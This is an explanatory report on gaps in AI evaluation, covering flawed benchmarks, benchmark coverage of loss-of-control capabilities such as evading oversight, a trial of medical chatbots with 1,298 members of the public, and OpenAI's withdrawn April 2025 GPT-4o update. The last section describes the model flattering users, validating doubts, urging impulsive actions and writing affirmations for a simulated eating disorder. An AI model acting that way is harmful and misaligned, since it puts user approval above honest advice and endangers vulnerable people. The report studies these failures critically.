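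The review covers papers from six leading conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out companies' private tests and newer benchmarks. It also gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight. Two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so small differences between the percentages mean little. But disagreement of that size is unlikely to explain why about five in six papers reported no statistical comparison.

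Benchmarks for agents have similar faults. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular ones. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Popular benchmarks also stop being informative once the best models' scores bunch together. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes a study that found high or very high levels of this problem in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

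An overall score can't show any of this. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench by examining individual problems, their tests and the models' attempts. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that everyone who publishes a score should also publish the models' answers to each question where possible, so that outsiders can look for such faults too. Its authors have collected more than 10.7 million such answers. Publishing questions makes it easier for them to end up in training data, but SWE-bench's problems were already public, so they already carried that risk.

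### What 194,955 questions didn't test

Even a well-made benchmark can leave an important risk untested. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such gaps by comparing benchmark questions with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code lists capabilities and tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should consider when they assess severe risks. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label each of 194,955 questions with the items on that list that it tested.

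They found no questions on three capabilities related to losing control of AI: evading human oversight, self-copying or self-improvement, and carrying out AI research. Only five questions tested autonomy, 31 tested offensive hacking, and 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, while more than 100,000 tested a model's tendency to make things up.

Later writers have overstated this result. Caban writes that the three capabilities have no coverage in "the entire public benchmark corpus", but Prandi and colleagues examined only six benchmarks. One of these, the general-knowledge test MMLU, supplied 59% of the questions. The researchers left out tests of coding and mathematics because they considered them less relevant to safety. That choice matters particularly for AI research, since much of the work is writing code. METR's time-horizon tests, designed to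 measure skills relevant to AI research, weren't among the six either.

The loss-of-control category as a whole had 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total. Nearly all of these concerned misalignment with human values. But Prandi and colleagues found that most tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, so a model could answer them perfectly and still deceive the people supervising it.

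Gemini's labels for capabilities were reasonably reliable, agreeing substantially with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. Counting questions is a cruder measure, because one realistic exercise in which an agent could disable its monitoring might reveal more than a thousand multiple-choice questions. The large count for making things up is also inflated, since most of it comes from MMLU, where the researchers treated any wrong answer to a factual question as a sign of that tendency. Their result supports the limited conclusion that good scores on these six popular tests provide almost no evidence about whether a model could escape human control.

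### Why developers keep using narrow benchmarks

Automatic tests are much cheaper than the alternatives. METR had to recruit maintainers and pay them by the hour, while a developer can rerun SWE-bench's tests on every new version of a model without a human reviewer. OpenAI praises GDPval, a benchmark in which experts write private tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, but acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

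Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that a lab with the best result on a well-known benchmark gains citations, downloads and public trust. Journalists also repeat the scores. A company has less to gain from publicising a test of whether its model can evade oversight, because a high score would alarm people and a low one would be hard to advertise as progress.

The same rewards can tempt companies to make their results look better. Branford and Kraft cite Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said the company's results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. They also describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and then used it to promote its o3 model. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, kept their partnership secret until they announced o3's results,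 and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. The secrecy left outsiders unable to judge the score properly when they first saw it, though none of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement.

Most of the gap can arise without dishonesty, because researchers, managers and customers can all have honest reasons to rely on the same score. The same pressures affect medical question sets and the tests companies run before updating a chatbot.

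### Whether narrow scores have tracked real progress

Defenders of benchmarks can point out that models with higher scores have generally been more useful. METR's maintainer study partly supports them. Newer models did better with the maintainers as well as on the tests, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mainly in code quality, which the tests don't measure. OpenAI's internal figures also show that agents completed twice as large a share of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026 as in March.

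People who distrusted benchmark trends could also have missed how fast AI was improving. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the long-term trend implied. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already seemed much too low.

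Such scores can also be uncertain. METR had so few long tasks that the true figure for Opus 4.6 could plausibly have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27 hours it reported in November is close to Cotra's original forecast, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Benchmarks have been a less reliable guide to how much work AI can take over. In early 2025, the best models could resolve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues, yet experienced open-source developers in a METR trial worked more slowly when they used AI. This may be partly because the developers had to check and repair code that a benchmark would have counted as correct. It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' judgments was growing. METR estimated that maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank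 to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

Public benchmarks have an advantage over more realistic evidence because outsiders can repeat them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. By contrast, OpenAI's critics can read the disputed SWE-bench tests for themselves.

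The maintainers in METR's study judged models released by September 2025, so their verdict may not apply to current ones. A new study could let current agents revise their patches after comments and record how much time maintainers spend on each patch before they are willing to merge it. METR has proposed a similar study comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch. Such a study would cost far more than running the hidden tests, but a software company could learn from it how much of its developers' time an agent could save.

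## Medical test scores and the public's use of the same models

Medical question benchmarks leave out the patient, much as SWE-bench leaves out the developers who have to maintain the code. MedQA, the most widely used, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A typical question describes a case in a paragraph, with the important symptoms, history and test results already picked out, and the model chooses one answer. This format suits an exam for future doctors, because medical schools can assess separately how students talk to patients. But a chatbot that advises the public has to ask about symptoms itself, because someone with gallstones may type only that their stomach hurts.

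Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, which humans pass with about 60%. In June 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in the free version of ChatGPT, performed about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations, according to *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). But people at home seldom have lab results or imaging, and Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham found most models were more accurate when they received both as well as text.

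### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about their symptoms. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, based on conditions from the common cold to subarachnoid hemorrhage. They revised each one until they agreed on the best next step, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that each patient should consider. The scenarios contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

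The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Participants chose a next step and named the conditions behind their choice. Each completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group.

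The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with what the models told participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Chose the right next step, given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

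Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of doing so (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If the chatbot users named a relevant condition in a third of cases, the control group would have done so in about 47%.

The chatbots made no significant difference to the choice of next step. Across all four groups, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

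The gap between 95% and a third may be somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that named several had more chances than a participant, who named 1.33 on average. But the next step allowed only one answer, and GPT-4o alone still scored about 20 points higher than its users. Participants earned only £2.25 each and weren't really ill, so some may not have tried hard. That could explain low scores in every group, but not why the control group was better at naming conditions.

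### Where the right answer got lost

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they were given the full scenario. Only about a third of participants' final answers included a relevant condition. More than half of the total drop therefore occurred between the conversations and the final answers.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

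A small omission could change the advice. Two participants given the subarachnoid hemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain, and a doctor would have asked about it.

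The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Some mistakes were entirely the chatbot's. In one conversation, it recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and also gave the Australian emergency number.

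If a company offers a chatbot to people without medical training, the chatbot's job includes asking the right questions and making the answer clear. This holds even though a developer could blame much of the failure on the users, who left out symptoms and ignored good advice. Doctors interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter.

### Whether cheaper tests predicted the result

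After the main study, the researchers checked whether a developer could have predicted these results without recruiting participants. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. For every combination of model and scenario, the model answered those questions correctly more often than participants using it named a relevant condition. In several cases, the model scored over 80% while its users scored below 20%.

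The MedQA scores also did little to show which scenarios would cause the most trouble. That finding is less certain, because there were only ten scenarios and some had few matching questions. Tinnitus had six, so a single answer could move its score by 17 percentage points. Random variation of that size would hide a moderate relationship.

The second test replaced the participants with simulated patients. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, read the scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right next step 57.3% of the time, which made the chatbots look considerably more helpful than they were to the real participants.

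The simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right next step either in all ten attempts or in none. Among GPT-4o users, when the simulated score for a scenario was 30 points higher, the human score was only about ten points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and human scores showed no relationship.

These results come from one model playing every patient with the same instructions, and a better simulation might predict more. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated users for triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, based on real conversations and checked by local teams. The developers report that fewer failures reached real users as a result, but some still did, partly because real conversations are longer and more varied, so they still recommend monitoring after launch. Simulated patients therefore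 seem useful for finding faults cheaply, but a poor basis for claiming that the public will get the right advice.

Scoring can be difficult even when the patient is simulated. In the Kenyan tests, the chatbot sent a case of vaginal bleeding for clinician review instead of emergency care. The evaluation team scored this as one level too low, while the clinical lead called it a miss.

### Newer models and trials that found a benefit

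The main objection to the Oxford-led trial is that its models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether their users would do better too.

Studies in this field often test old models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 publications and found that only 2.5% were randomised, controlled or prospective studies. Among randomised trials that named a model, the median trial tested one released 21 months before publication, and 62% tested a model family that its developer had discontinued. They attribute this more to researchers' choice of models than to the time trials take. In this case, though, publication caused much of the delay, because the paper came out almost 16 months after the last participant finished.

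Newer trials suggest that a different style of conversation can prevent some of the loss. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a Google chatbot. One let users guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four, which drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, were about 28% more accurate on average. The versions differed in their instructions, so the gain came from how the chatbot ran the conversation, not from extra medical training.

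Clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the chatbot, but they couldn't ask questions of their own. Breda and colleagues checked accuracy using the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and counted the chatbot as correct if that diagnosis was among its top five suggestions. This doesn't show whether users recognised the right suggestion or sought the right care, and in the Oxford-led trial more correct answers were lost at that stage than before it. The study by Breda and colleagues also had no group without AI.

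A second Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), compared a structured chatbot with a plain one among 802 adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. In a survey after the conversation, 73.8% of respondents who used the structured version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one. Clinicians also rated the structured version's preparation as more comprehensive, but their ratings didn't correlate significantly with the patients' ratings.

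Feeling prepared is therefore weak evidence of having received good advice. In the Oxford-led trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they had done no better. Tan and colleagues compared two chatbots with each other, so their study can't show whether either is better than a search engine or a list of questions on paper.

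Users with medical training benefited most. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on written cases. Those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which findings to report and can judge whether an answer makes sense, so the result is weak evidence of how the general public would do.

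A trial in China comes closest to repeating the comparison with a newer model. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 people each read one of 48 short cases and guessed the cause and the care needed. They then revised their answers using either DeepSeek or a search engine. Asking for a guess first is an improvement because it separates what people already knew from what the tool added. But the researchers excluded chatbot users who finished in under six minutes and search users who finished in under three. If hurried people do worse, the stricter limit for chatbot users could make the chatbot look better. The registry lists the trial as complete but gives no results.

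So the objection is fair. These studies make it plausible that a current chatbot that interviews its users would do better than the 2024 models did, but they don't show that members of the public who use one make better decisions than people who look up their symptoms online.

### What a test of the wider task would cost

A test of the wider task would give a current model to people without medical training, let them describe the problem in their own words, and score what they decide to do. It would need a comparison group using whatever they otherwise would, which now includes search engines with AI summaries. It should also count triage errors of too little urgency separately from those of too much. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* notes that too little urgency can delay life-saving treatment, while too much mainly adds to demand for health care.

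Testing a model with members of the public takes about two months and a few thousand pounds, which is modest for a company about to offer health advice to millions of people. Paying 1,298 participants £2.25 each comes to about £2,900, and collecting the data took less than eight weeks. Seven doctors also had to write and review the scenarios, and the researchers ran three small pilots. Running 236 multiple-choice questions, by comparison, takes minutes and costs very little. A developer could use the same scenarios to test several models if it keeps them out of the training data.

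In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, compared such testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines. A trial that measured patients' health would need to be about as large as those trials. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial of a tool for clinicians, not the public, with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan facilities. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the others, and the adjusted difference was not significant. With failures this rare, a trial would need about 10,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%.

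After testing a model on written scenarios, developers can run smaller studies before a trial of that size. In one Google study, physicians watched a chatbot take medical histories from 98 real patients. The physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, and people who use a chatbot at home have no physician watching. A follow-up study could ask home users what they decided after the conversation, then have a clinician assess whether they needed more urgent care than they sought.

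## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

People can like a chatbot's advice without benefiting from it, as GPT-4o's users did in the Oxford-led trial. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, largely because the users who tried it liked it. The company withdrew the update within days because the model now agreed with people far too readily.

### Five days in April

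OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident. A more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May.

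Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattering or agreeable answers that look better to the person rating them but aren't. Flattery is the mildest form, and OpenAI said the updated GPT-4o also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and it wrote them.

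It is hard to say how much harm the update did. Platformer treats how much chatbots trigger or worsen mental illness as an open question. The update was also live for only about five days before another version of GPT-4o replaced it, so any harm it did is hard to separate from the effects of GPT-4o in general.

### How approval entered the training

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers with a set of reward signals. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI sets the weight of each signal.

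The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the update's other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

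In a hypothetical example, a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank or a flattering answer. The main signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the approval signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval | Total for the frank answer | Total for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

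If two changes each move 20% of the weight to approval, the frank answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights. It called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that isolates the effect of any one change.

### What each launch check could find

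OpenAI ran several checks on the combined model before release. The results below come from its second account, except for the frontier-risk entry, which is inferred from the company's rules.

| Check | What it was built to detect | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Weak maths, coding, chat, personality or general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Problems that automatic tests and user trials miss | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
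| Safety tests | Mainly help for malicious users, plus bad answers about suicide or health | No failure reported |
| Frontier-risk tests, for the most capable models | Ability to help with attacks such as bioweapons or hacking | Probably not required |
| A/B test, comparing versions among a small number of users | Which version users preferred and how they used it | Users seemed to like the update |

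No launch test measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of launch testing. The safety tests focused mostly on users who wanted to hurt somebody else, whereas a sycophantic model may harm a sincere user who asks for advice.

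The A/B test involved ordinary users, but it could easily favour the behaviour OpenAI needed it to catch. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer when they read it. A user who is told that quitting their job tomorrow would be brave may like the answer, then quit and regret it a month later. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

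The test also wasn't independent of the training. OpenAI trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, then used the same kind of data to judge whether it had improved. A good result was some evidence that the training had worked as designed, but weak evidence that the answers were better for people.

Averages would also have hidden harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. Even if the update gave all seven much worse answers, the overall approval rate would hardly change, and some of them might press thumbs-up.

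### What happened to the testers' doubts

Only the expert testers noticed a sign of the problem, in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks" and runs to catch such problems. But they didn't identify sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and others could say only that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the update's good scores. It launched the update and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

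The decision to release the update despite testers' doubts looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. OpenAI hasn't said how many testers had doubts, or how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If testers felt uneasy before most releases, ignoring their doubts again was an ordinary mistake.

OpenAI had other options besides launching or cancelling the update. It could have asked the testers to find examples of what bothered them, or given the update to volunteers for a few weeks. The company has since said it will sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" phase of this kind. A short delay would have done little harm, since the update wasn't urgent.

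### Why the safety framework didn't apply

Nine days before the update, the company had published a new version of its formal process for the gravest risks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

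- plausible: there is an identifiable way for the capability to lead to severe harm;
- measurable: tests can follow how close a model is to enabling that harm;
- severe: the harm could reach the level defined above;
- net new: people couldn't already cause it with the tools available in 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualified for tracking. OpenAI designated five more areas for research, including a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards. Persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked until then, was on neither list.

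OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion risks didn't fit the criteria. It also argued that many of them need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving persuasion from a core risk to a matter for regulation or its ordinary usage rules. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion should at least have remained a research category.

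Keeping persuasion on the list would probably not have stopped the April update. The framework covers smaller updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and a change of personality normally wouldn't. Tests of persuasion also tend to measure whether a model can change someone's mind, while a sycophantic model agrees with what the person already thinks.

The framework mattered more for how it divided the company's attention. A group of senior staff reviews the tracked risks and advises OpenAI's leadership, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI admitted in May that its review of everything else about a model's behaviour had been "less robust and formalized".

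At ChatGPT's scale, that division is hard to defend on severity alone. If sycophantic advice led to grave injury for one in 100,000 of its 500 million weekly users, 5,000 people would be injured, enough to count as severe harm under the framework's definition. The harm might still not meet the last criterion, because a company can withdraw a bad update, but only if it notices the harm.

### Tests added since the withdrawal

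In May 2025, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against the model was people's judgement. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reported that the main GPT-5 model did nearly three times better than the latest GPT-4o at avoiding sycophancy in prepared conversations. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI was now using A/B tests to measure sycophancy as well as what people liked.

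OpenAI added two more subjects to its standard tests in October 2025, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). One was emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot at the expense of other people or obligations. The other was mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Of April's 500 million users, that would be 750,000 and 350,000 people. These numbers are rough because such conversations are rare and hard to detect reliably.

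OpenAI ran the new tests on the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT used in August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that only 27.3% of that model's answers on mental health were acceptable, and 50.7% of those on emotional reliance. The October version scored 92.6% and 97.6%. The August scores make the model look worse than it was in normal use, because OpenAI had built the tests around cases its models handled badly. But GPT-5 had launched with good sycophancy results, so a test designed after one failure did not measure closely related ones.

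Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o saw a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable answers in difficult mental health conversations and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance. The comparison is with an older model, so these figures can't confirm or refute the automatic scores. The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71–77% of the time.

Later models haven't improved steadily. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model in both new areas. The company has since moved to longer tests in which a simulated user keeps pushing the model towards a bad answer. The table shows the share of each model's messages that complied with policy, as reported in OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6.

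| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.5 was worse than its predecessor in all three areas. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered on mental health but not on self-harm, and OpenAI released it anyway, so a lower score doesn't automatically block a launch. That may be defensible, because the test conversations are deliberately extreme. When OpenAI replayed ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it estimated that disallowed mental health answers would fall from 0.03% with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. Sycophancy is harder to track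 because the GPT-5.6 card has no separate section on it.

The replay method goes furthest towards finding problems that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. The company then searches the new answers for bad behaviour, including kinds it hasn't seen before. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the method's estimates of how often 20 known problems would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

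Replaying conversations might well have exposed the April update's sycophancy, which was common enough for users to notice within days. But the method generates only one answer at a time, so it could miss harm that builds up as a user and a chatbot encourage each other over weeks. It also can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

All these scores come from OpenAI's own tests. Outsiders can't see its private conversations, but the company found that they could make useful estimates from WildChat, a public collection of chats. Those estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent data. An independent group could use the same approach to check claims about sycophancy.

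### A missing test, an overruled warning or a commercial motive

OpenAI's own account is good evidence that a test was missing. The company knew about sycophancy and had told its models to avoid it, but didn't measure it before launch. A decent test would probably have caught the problem in the April update. Public benchmarks have similar gaps, but this one was easier to close because OpenAI had already written down the behaviour it wanted.

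The evidence for a commercial motive is more circumstantial. OpenAI rewarded the model for pleasing customers, judged it partly by how they used it, and based the final decision to launch on their approval. A company that sells subscriptions has an obvious interest in doing these things. But neither account mentions revenue or competitors, though OpenAI would have had reason to leave them out. The quick withdrawal doesn't settle the matter either, because keeping an update users were mocking would also have been bad for business. Nothing in the two accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model.

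OpenAI's decision to overrule its expert testers best explains what went wrong. No set of tests covers everything, as the mental health scores showed again a few months later, and OpenAI employed these testers to catch what the tests missed. They noticed something, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than the approval scores, which came from the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem. OpenAI's promise to let human judgement block a launch addresses this directly. Outsiders could assess that promise more easily if the company published how often its testers have objected since then, and which of those models it released anyway.
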